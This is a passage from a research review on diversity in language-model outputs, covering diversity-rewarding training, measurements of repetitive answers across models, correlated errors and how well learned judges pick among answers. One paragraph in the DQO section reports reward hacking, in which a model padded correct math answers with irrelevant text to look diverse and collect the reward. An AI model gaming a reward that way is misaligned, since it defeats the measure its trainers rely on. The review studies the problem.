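where r(yᵢ) is the quality score of answer i, α is the weight on diversity, I is the matrix with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. The change also softens the treatment of copies. For four answers, det(L + I) is 16 if they are all unrelated, 9 if they form two pairs of copies, and 5 if they are all the same. On a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 for four copies to 1 for four unrelated answers, the two pairs get 0.51. Mean pairwise distance would give them 0.67, so DQO is still stricter, but it no longer treats one duplicate as total failure.

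Each answer gets credit for what it adds to the set:

log [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

where L₋ᵢ is the matrix without answer i. In a set of two, an unrelated answer earns ln 2 = 0.69 and a copy earns ln 1.5 = 0.41. The training divides quality scores by an estimate of their maximum, so with α = 1 the difference of 0.29 is worth a little over a quarter of the highest quality score. A wetlands plan that the reward model rated slightly below a levee plan could then earn more overall.

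The main experiments compared DQO with training on reward alone and with other diversity methods, including the entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable word choices. Dolly contains general instructions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The wording column shows the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across ten answers.

| Training | Dolly wording | Dolly, one answer | Dolly, best of ten | GSM8K wording | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, best of ten |
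|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 | 0.38 | 77.0 | 92.6 |

DQO gave the most consistent results in this table. The entropy bonus lowered quality a lot on Dolly but did slightly better than DQO on both GSM8K scores. Another method, which favours unlikely answers, nearly matched DQO on Dolly. On GSM8K it raised the wording score to 0.86 and lowered the best-of-ten score to 80.4.

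The rise in DQO's best-of-ten score on Dolly is weak evidence of greater variety. The score is 0.35 points higher than with reward alone, but the score for one answer is also 0.27 points higher, so the gap between one answer and the best of ten grew only from 2.74 to 2.82.

Strengthening the diversity reward by raising α from 1 to 2 increased the score for distinct four-word sequences on Dolly from 0.69 to 0.82, but it reduced the quality of a single answer from 5.92 to 5.42, below that of the reward-only model. When each training set had only two answers, the wording was no more varied than without the diversity reward.

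The quality scores on Dolly came from the reward model used in training, so they can't show whether DQO learned to exploit that model's mistakes. The variety scores in the table depend on wording. GPT-4o-mini also judged DQO's answers to be more varied, which is better evidence that they differ in meaning, but only a small human check supports its judgments.

The model exploited the diversity reward when the researchers judged the quality of mathematics answers only by whether they were correct. It learned to solve the problem first and then add random or irrelevant text, which made its answers look different from each other while still earning the quality reward. The researchers switched to a reward model for mathematics to prevent this. A flood planner with the same incentive could attach a different irrelevant appendix to each copy of the levee plan, and a judge that checked only whether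 the levee was sound would accept every copy.

### Trajectory balance

Unlike ordinary language models, *diffusion language models* start with a text whose words are all hidden and reveal some of them in each round, so the same answer can emerge in many different orders, or *trajectories*. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning narrows the set of trajectories such a model uses, which they call *trajectory locking*. The reward depends only on the finished answer, so when two trajectories lead to the same answer, training reinforces the more common one more strongly, just as it favors a common answer over an equally good rare one. Trajectory locking can also reduce the variety of answers, since a model that follows only one trajectory can produce only one answer.

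Their remedy, TraFL, trains towards a fixed target:

p*(τ) = p_ref(τ) · exp(β · r) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory, r is the reward for its final answer, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same kind of target that a KL penalty gives in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that a larger β now means a stronger reward. It keeps the starting model's odds between equally good answers. TraFL differs in how it tries to reach that target. For each sampled trajectory it computes

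δ = log p(τ) − log p_ref(τ) − β · r + log Z

and training reduces the square of δ. A small extra network learns log Z for each prompt.

Suppose a levee plan and a wetlands plan earn the same reward, but training has made the levee plan ten times as likely as it was in the reference model and left the wetlands plan's probability unchanged. Their values of δ then differ by ln 10, or about 2.3. No choice of Z can make both zero, so further training lowers the levee plan's probability and raises the wetlands plan's. An objective that counted only the reward would score the two equally.

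The correction works only while both plans appear in the samples. A model that writes only levee plans can have a δ of zero for all of them, because log Z can absorb the change in their probability. TraFL samples five answers per prompt in training, so a rare kind of answer may go uncorrected for a long time. Training also approximates log p(τ), since diffusion models don't provide the exact value.

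Ahmadi and colleagues tested TraFL on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model with 8 billion weights. They trained separate versions for mathematics and programming, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They checked the mathematics against answer keys and the programs with test suites, so no learned judge affected the quality scores. They compared TraFL with two other training methods for diffusion models on four benchmarks, using two maximum answer lengths for each. Only TraFL improved on the starting model in all eight combinations of benchmark and length. It also did best at every difficulty level of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems not used in its training.

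The gains in *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, persisted as k increased to 16. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both Pass@1 and Pass@16. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt scores 10% on Pass@1 and 81% on Pass@16. A method that narrows a model's answers too far can therefore do well on Pass@1 and badly on Pass@16.

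Pass@k counts solved problems, not the different ways of solving them, so a model that always used the same correct method would get full marks. Ahmadi and colleagues treat GPT-5.4's verdicts as further evidence that the improvements came with a broader range of correct solutions. But when GPT-5.4 compared only correct programs, it favoured the base model about as often as the version with extra training. That suggests the extra training left the variety among correct programs about the same, which is still useful if the model now solves more problems.

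### From captions to plans

Two members of an ensemble can write in recognisably different styles and still propose the same thing. Letzelter and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five adapters had written each AudioCaps caption. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When a single adapter had produced all five captions, it was right only 23% of the time. But the classifier used embeddings designed to represent style independently of content, so this mainly shows that the adapters differ in style.

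Their sample captions differ in content more for some clips than for others. For a clip of a man, dogs and birds, all five captions mention the man and at least one dog, and only one adds the birds. For a clip of a motorboat, one caption correctly mentions a boat motor and another wrongly mentions an aircraft engine.

Captions also leave less room for disagreement than plans do, because they describe an existing scene that the people writing the reference captions all saw or heard. Mathematics problems can often be solved in many ways but usually have one answer. Two flood plans can both be sound and still burden different neighbourhoods, and none of these experiments tested whether a model learns to offer people a choice between such plans.

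The caption scores would be hard to adapt to plans because they reward resemblance to something a person has already written. If the reference plans were five engineers' levee plans, a sound wetlands plan would score badly. Replacing the references with a reward model would bring back the judge's biases.

A more relevant test would use complete plans, group those in each set by the decisions the council cares about, and count the groups. Engineers would rate each plan's soundness without seeing the learned judge's score. The comparison should include an ordinary model told to write five different plans, because in the audio tests with five beams, a single adapter with a better search method did about as well as five adapters.

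## Measurements of released models: how many different options they offer

Most organisations that want a range of plans will use released models. They can sample one model many times or take plans from several vendors. Researchers have measured the variety from both approaches, mostly in short answers to open-ended requests.

### Fifty answers from one model

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, for things like slogans, short essays, metaphors and tips on managing co-workers. Three raters checked each request, and for 89 of the 100, a majority agreed that it could have several good answers. In about a third of the individual ratings, the rater thought the request had more than 20 good answers.

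The main comparison covered 25 models from 2024 and early 2025, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1. Jiang and colleagues then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. The average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request.

Models gave only slightly more varied answers to requests that allowed more answers. Across 42 models, the average similarity between answers was 0.80 for requests that at least one rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the rest. Rewording a request also increased variety only slightly. The average similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to different paraphrases of one request.

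Very small models gave less repetitive answers. For a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, the average similarity between answers exceeded 0.8 on 24% of requests, compared with 74% for the version with 72 billion. But small models also make more mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure quality, so some of the extra variety may be worthless.

To give a sense of scale, the researchers also paired answers at random from the whole collection, and these pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They caution that this range is not a matched baseline. Two flood plans for one city would score far above 0.2 even if one proposed levees and the other proposed moving everybody out.

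### How similar are answers with different ideas?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They took answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. They used the original answers from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models and separated the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the main idea in each answer.

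Answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, so a score above 0.8 doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. But the pairs in the Hivemind study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. The stricter comparison therefore still shows some repetition, though much less than the comparison with 0.1–0.2 suggests.

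How people would score is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Counting ideas avoids having to interpret similarity scores. In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues had models write a metaphor about time, and described the answers as forming two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of the original answers compared time to, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving.

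They also repeated the test with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 750 answers, 81% used a river. Among the 617 that chose one metaphor instead of listing several, 85% used a river. The effective number of metaphors in those 617 answers, across all 15 models, was 1.86, which is slightly less variety than two equally common metaphors would give.

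Time was the least varied of 12 topics when the researchers measured similarity within each model. In a separate labelling of all 12 topics, the effective number of ideas was about 3.3.

Repetition still seems to be a problem in newer models. Within a single model, similarity averaged 0.805 over the 12 topics, in line with the original study. The two studies used different requests, so the comparison can't show whether repetition has become slightly better or worse. The test also predates the newest models of autumn 2026.

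### Plans from different vendors

Buying plans from several vendors may not add much variety, because different models can also give similar answers. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max at the top of that range. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

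In the worst case, the vendors' models would behave like ensemble members trained separately on the same data, and taking one plan from each would give no more variety than taking several plans from one model.

The real figures are more encouraging than this extreme case. In the full results, four models from different developers (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B) gave answers with an average similarity of 0.87 within each model and 0.77 between models. By the Vendi formula, four answers with a similarity of 0.87 have an effective number of about 1.5, and four at 0.77 have about 1.9. Four answers at 0.71, the typical similarity between different ideas, would have only about 2.1.

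On this rough estimate, mixing vendors closes more than half the gap between repeated answers and different ideas. But the embeddings may be picking up each vendor's habits of wording. Two models can both compare time to a river in different styles, and the time metaphors show that most answers pooled from many models can still make that same comparison.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request, picked out the 50 most similar to each other, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were indistinguishable, the count would be about 22. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody has measured the count for 25 writers with really different approaches.

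Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble may lack real diversity if its models share training data and methods, but they did not establish why the models converge. Vendors may have used overlapping internet text, similar post-training, or text written by each other's models. For a buyer, the fact that two models come from different vendors is therefore weak evidence that their ideas come from different sources.

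### Mistakes that models share

A second vendor could also help the council by not repeating the first vendor's mistakes. Tests with answer keys show how often models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. Related models agreed most. But in one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Agreement was also higher between more accurate models, so a council made up of each vendor's best model may combine the models most likely to share errors.

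*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 answered 160 of the questions incorrectly. If the models had guessed at random among nine wrong options, about eight would have chosen the most popular one. Instead, all 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others.

Two models can give the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict simply because some wrong answers are plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it estimates from all the other models' answers how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Agreement above that rate suggests a cause specific to the pair.

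That baseline is right for finding out which models resemble each other, but it hides mistakes that all the models share. If every model makes the same plausible mistake about how much water a wetland can hold, no pair of models will look unusually similar, but every wetlands plan on the shortlist will contain the mistake. The council would need an engineer or a source outside the models to catch it.

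### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 from different stages of training to find when the model became repetitive, which comparing finished models can't show. Each version has about seven billion weights. The 15 tasks included summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions.

The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 went through the same three stages of post-training: training on example answers, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Six other versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

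| Version | Example answers | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Olmo 3's biggest losses of variety came from training on example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards, so a reward model's small biases can't explain most of the collapse. The examples were probably not very varied. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million examples used for Think.

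Instruct started from the Think version already trained on those examples, then trained on 2.2 million more from a wider range of sources. This typically restored about 40% of the lost variety, but preference training then removed much of it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affect when variety collapses and how sharply. The two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they contained written-out reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

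Other research found the main loss of variety at a different stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Both stages can evidently reduce variety, and their relative effect probably depends on the data.

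The 93% for reinforcement learning alone may be high because that training changed the models very little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the six versions got between 50% and 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The type of reward also made a difference. Versions trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those trained on programs that either passed or failed their tests kept 88%.

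On tasks with checkable answers, part of the loss of variety comes from the removal of wrong answers. This accounts for nearly all of the loss on HumanEval and about a sixth on IFEval. The rest is a loss of variety among correct answers.

This narrowing limits the benefit of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same procedure lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often the misconception. A council that finds 60 levee plans in a pool of 100 should not treat them as 60 independent pieces of evidence for levees.

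The loss was especially large on contested questions. On PRISM, which covers values and controversial subjects, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. Deciding which neighbourhood should bear the cost of flood protection is more like those questions than like school mathematics, and it has no agreed correct answer to justify the loss of variety.

### Changing how the model samples

The easiest way to make the plans more varied is to raise the temperature. Doubling it from 1 to 2 replaces the odds between any two possible next words with their square root, so odds of 16 to 1 become 4 to 1. But this applies to every word in the plan, including those where the alternatives are wrong, so high temperatures soon produce nonsense.

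*Min-p* sampling is meant to prevent this by excluding words that are much less likely than the most likely one. At a min-p of 0.1, if the most likely next word has a probability of 50%, the model can't choose any word below 5%. Jiang and colleagues tried this setting with a temperature of 2. It produced fewer near-identical answers, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, and 81% above 0.7. The second figure means little because different ideas typically score about 0.7.

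Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p is a poor test of whether changes at the time of use can restore variety. Schaeffer and two co-authors had earlier reanalysed the human ratings collected by min-p's developers and found no advantage in diversity over ordinary sampling. The original Hivemind paper called for solutions in training. A revised version describes changes at the time of use as an important part of the solution, but says that relying on them alone would burden users.

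Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning was making Olmo 3's answers more alike by having the Think versions answer without it. Variety hardly changed, apart from small increases on stories and IFEval, while accuracy dropped by 8% to 32%, depending on the task. The researchers conclude that the loss of variety is in the model's weights and "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing only how people use the finished model.

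That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. Skipping the reasoning is only one possible change, and all the answers were sampled separately at a fairly low temperature of 0.6. The experiment did not test asking the model for several different answers at once.

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) samples a short summary or a few keywords at a high temperature, then writes the full answer from them at a lower one. Ordinary sampling chooses an answer's idea and wording together, and a higher temperature mostly varies the wording. Changing one word in a summary such as "buy out the lowest homes" is more likely to change the whole plan than changing one word in a ten-page levee plan. The paper reports more varied chat answers with no loss of reward, and a better chance of solving mathematics and programming problems within several attempts.

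### Asking for several answers at once

The wording of a request can also increase variety, though perhaps less than it seems. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new versions of their metaphor requests. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, they told it to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose.

The poet prompt nearly tripled a measure of how many directions the pooled embeddings varied in, from 44 to 120. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. However, the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were good.

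A more direct approach is to ask for a list. A model that writes five plans in one reply can take the earlier ones into account, whereas plans written in separate replies can easily repeat each other because the model doesn't see the others. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared separate sampling with asking for all the answers in a single reply, and with asking for them one at a time while showing the model its previous answers. Both alternatives produced more variety than separate sampling, at similar quality. The measures covered wording and the sequence of calculations, so they don't show directly whether lists contain more kinds of plan.

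*Verbalized sampling* also asks the model for the probability of each option in the list. A version quoted by VentureBeat asks for five responses "with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Verbalized Sampling* to counter what they call typicality bias. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their preferences favours the most typical answer. A model asked for a single plan then gives the typical one, but if it is asked for a range of plans, its typical response should include some less common ones.

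Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that this increased diversity in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of a direct request, without making answers less accurate or less safe. The model writes the stated probabilities as part of its answer, so a wetlands plan marked "10%" need not appear in 10% of separate samples, let alone represent 10% of engineering practice.

Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list of answers rather than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, a Llama model with eight billion weights covered 92% of the valid answers after the plain request and 94% when it also had to give probabilities. GPT-4o covered 93% after the plain request and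 87% with probabilities.

These results contradict a strict reading of Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion. If a better request can bring out different answers, the finished model must still be able to produce them, even if separate samples rarely include them. Prompting can therefore recover some variety without retraining.

It probably doesn't recover all the lost variety. If Zhang, Yu and colleagues' multipliers applied to Olmo 3's stories, the embedding distance would rise from 0.20 to between 0.32 and 0.42, still below the base model's 0.54.

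*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) gives more direct evidence that prompting alone leaves some variety unused. It replaced some layers of post-trained models with the same layers from before post-training, and used the verbalized sampling prompt with both the altered and the ordinary post-trained models. In all three model families tested, the altered models gave more varied answers and remained highly accurate.

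The flood council can't swap layers in a model it rents from a vendor, but it can change its prompts. It could ask for 20 one-sentence proposals in a single reply instead of requesting one complete plan 100 times, then remove the duplicates and have a model write out each remaining proposal separately. The council could read all 20 sentences itself and see, before any scoring, whether they included the channel around the city.

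## Tests of learned judges against human ratings

If the pool holds more proposals than the council can read, a learned judge will select the ones the council sees. Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its scores with people's ratings of the same answers. A judge can do fairly well on this test and still choose badly among the answers to a single request.

### Twenty-five people per answer

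Jiang and colleagues, who measured how alike models' answers are, also studied how well models rate such answers. They took 50 of their open-ended requests, sorted the models' answers to each into 15 clusters and drew one answer from each cluster. Twenty-five people rated each of these 750 answers for quality from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. They also made ten pairs of answers per request, and 25 people per pair said which answer was better or that the two were similar, giving 12,500 preferences. Preference datasets often have about three raters per item, too few to tell an answer everyone finds mediocre from one some people love and others hate.

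The researchers compared people's average ratings with perplexity scores from 56 language models, quality scores from six reward models, and grades from four language-model judges. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A model that gives every word in the text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and the researchers counted lower perplexity as better. The four judges came from two models, GPT-4o and an open grading model called Prometheus, each run with two different sets of instructions.

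Over all 750 answers, the average correlation with people's ratings was 0.361 for perplexity, 0.330 for the reward models and 0.305 for the judges. The best reward model reached 0.46 and the worst 0.08. On average, perplexity, which reflects how familiar a text is to a language model, predicted people's ratings about as well as models built to predict preferences.

The paper's main text names Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, but its figure and table captions name Spearman's, which compares only rank orders. The correlations given here come from tables labelled Spearman, but the paper doesn't make clear which name is correct.

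### Similar quality and disagreement

Jiang and colleagues expected models to do worse on answers of similar quality. To find such answers, they removed outliers with *Tukey's fences*, a standard method that takes the range holding the middle half of the average ratings and discards any answer rated more than k times that range's width beyond either end. At the strictest setting, k = 0.5, 598 of the 750 answers remained. The reward models' average correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.21, and GPT-4o's correlation when grading overall quality fell from 0.43 to 0.28. Correlations also fell for pairs of answers when the researchers kept only the 60% to 95% that the most raters had called similar.

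They also ranked answers by how much they divided the raters, using the entropy of each answer's 25 ratings, which is highest when raters use all five grades equally often. Among the 120 most disputed answers, the average correlation for perplexity fell from 0.361 to 0.170, while those for the reward models and the judges fell only to 0.292 and 0.287. Among the 30 most disputed, all three averages were within about 0.1 of zero.

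Thirty answers are too few to support a strong conclusion, since a correlation from so small a sample has a standard error of nearly 0.2. The result also depends on how one defines disagreement. When the researchers instead ranked answers by the share of raters outside the majority, the reward models' correlation on the top 30 was 0.378, slightly higher than on the full set.

The disagreement score for pairs has a flaw of its own:

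disagreement = 1 − (M + T/2)/N

Here M is the number of votes for the more popular answer, T is the number of ties and N is the number of raters. An even split with no ties scores 0.5. The score is also 0.5 if every rater calls the two answers similar, because M is then 0 and T equals N. The "disputed" pairs can therefore include pairs that all raters agreed were similar.

### Does a narrower range explain the fall?

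A statistician would expect some of these drops even from a judge that is equally accurate everywhere. If its errors stay the same size while the real differences in quality shrink, the errors hide more of those differences and the correlation falls. For Pearson's coefficient, the expected value is

r′ = r · u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation on the full set and u is the spread of human ratings in the subset divided by their spread in the full set. If average ratings follow a bell curve, keeping the middle 80%, 60% or 40% of answers gives a u of 0.66, 0.46 or 0.30. The table compares the resulting predictions with the correlations that Jiang and colleagues found when they chose the most similar answers from the whole collection.

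| Answers kept | Perplexity: found (predicted) | Reward models: found (predicted) | Judges: found (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.18 (0.23) | 0.16 (0.21) |
| 60% | 0.24 (0.18) | 0.18 (0.16) | 0.14 (0.15) |
| 40% | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.12 (0.09) |

The narrower range accounts for most of the fall, so these results give little reason to think that models are especially weak at close calls. The narrower range probably also explains part of the disagreement result, because an answer whose ratings spread over the whole scale has an average near the middle.

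When the researchers instead chose similar answers within each request, the reward models' correlation fell only from 0.330 to 0.300 with 40% of the answers kept. This small drop is weak evidence that the models can rank answers to the same request, because the correlation apparently still pools all 50 requests. A judge could keep a respectable correlation just by predicting which requests tend to get good answers.

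### How small differences in score remove options

The statistical reply is about why the correlations are weak, but it doesn't make the judge's ranking of similar plans any more reliable. Best-of-n selection follows that ranking however small the differences are.

Suppose 13 of 25 residents prefer a levee plan, 12 prefer a wetlands plan, and both plans get the same average rating. A judge that scores levee plans 7.1 and wetlands plans 6.9 makes only a small error on each. But if scores vary little within each type, levee plans fill the shortlist, and the plan that 12 of the 25 residents wanted is gone before the council debates it. In the earlier example with two equally good types of plan, a bias of half a standard deviation halved one type's share.

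A judge's errors threaten variety mainly when they consistently favour one kind of plan. A judge that ranked similar plans at random would be no help in choosing between them, but it would leave the mix of plans roughly as it was. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether their models' errors depended on the kind of answer, so their results show that judges are unreliable on close calls, but not which options people would lose.

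Their comparison also uses the average rating, which can hide disagreement among the public. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer in a Thai bar exam that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. Three language-model judges scored it between 5.5 and 6, close to the human average of 5.3, although no examiner gave it a score in that range. Choosing judges by their agreement with that average would exclude any judge that agreed with the first examiner. Similarly, a judge chosen for its agreement with the average resident could consistently mark down a plan that a minority badly wants.

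### Good correlation and poor choices

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) distinguishes how well a judge predicts which requests get good answers from how well it picks the best answer to one request. The main test used 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each request had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with quality scores already stored with the answers, which the paper calls proxies for true quality. The study collected no new human ratings, so it tests judges against people less directly than Jiang and colleagues' study does.

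The main result is the *recovery rate*, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

Each term is an average quality. If four plans have quality scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages 0.74. A judge whose picks average 0.78 achieves about a quarter of the possible gain over random picking.

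GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference across all answers, but its recovery rate was only 21%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Landesberg explains the gap by subtracting each request's average from its scores and correlating what remains. This within-request correlation was only 0.27. Differences between requests made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's. Some requests get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge whose scores reflect this has a higher overall correlation. Knowing that plans for one city tend to be better than plans for another would not help the flood council choose a plan for its river.

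Ties were another problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. Two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same request were tied, and in 99% of cases at least two answers shared the top score.

Adding a deliberately bad fifth answer for each request raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, although it was no better at separating the other four answers. The correlation rose because the answers now varied more in quality, which is the range effect in reverse. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a correlation of 0.82 for a judge that is poor at choosing between serious plans.

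Five judges scored a shared sample of 500 requests, and the overall correlation was higher than the within-request one for all of them:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-request correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

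Weak selection is therefore not inevitable, at least by this reference. GPT-5.2 is much better than the other judges, but without fresh human ratings it is hard to say how much of its lead comes from resembling whatever produced the stored scores.

Asking a judge to compare two answers directly can break ties. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced GPT-5's ties from 60% to 4% and raised its recovery from 21% to 61%, although 500 easy pairs inflated these recovery rates. But when judges compared every pair among four answers, they did worse than when they scored each answer separately. Recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 result comes from only 40 requests. Its separate scores recovered 80% there but 21% in the main test, so small trials like this are hard to interpret.

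The flood council would probably sample its whole pool from one model, which may be even harder for a judge. In a pilot with four samples from one Llama model per request, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 2% of the possible gain. The pilot had only 24 requests and used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports another small test, on 30 factual questions with four candidate answers each. The judge picked a correct answer 3 times, compared with 4 for always taking the first candidate and 6 for taking the most common answer. When the judge could overrule the other rules only with certified evidence, the number of correct answers rose to 8.

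Low recovery doesn't necessarily reduce variety. If 40 plans share the top score and the software draws five of them at random, the shortlist will roughly reflect the mix among those 40. Direct comparisons force the judge to choose between nearly equal plans, which gives any consistent preference more chances to affect the shortlist. Landesberg cites earlier work in which pairwise comparison amplified judges' biases. Ties between good plans may therefore be worth keeping, provided the software picks among them at random rather than taking the first ones in the file.

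### Judges that favour models like themselves

A judge may consistently prefer some plans because it is similar to the model that wrote them. Earlier studies by Liu and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues found that language models favour their own text. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether using a different model as the judge solves the problem.

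They measured the similarity of two models by how often they give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong answers. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, with ten options per question. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 64% of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.3. The full version of κ uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their final choices.

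Thirty-nine models then answered 8,707 of the questions again without seeing the options, and nine judges marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation reflects real quality, since good judges resemble good models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. In one example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

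Shared mistakes may explain much of this. A judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. A judge from another vendor helps only if it wouldn't make the same mistake. The experiment used answers that were either right or wrong, so it can't show whether judges also favour similar models when the choice depends on values.

Evidence about familiar text is less direct. Jiang and colleagues found that people, on average, also gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, meaning text that language models can predict more easily. People may like familiar text, which would fit the typicality bias behind verbalized sampling, or clear writing may be both easier to predict and better. A more decisive test would have judges rate the same plan in common and uncommon wording, and then rate an ordinary and an unusual plan that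 engineers consider equally sound.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that language-model judges differed considerably in how strongly they preferred content unique to one response. It warns that choosing a judge by accuracy or correlation with human judgments can hide these differences. For a council that wants variety, how a judge treats unusual content may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

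### Several judges instead of one

A panel of judges helps with errors that only one judge makes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined the scores of several reward models, both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished answers. These ensembles did better than single reward models, and did best when their members came from separate pretraining runs instead of differing only in the final stage of training. But language models could still exploit errors that all the members shared.

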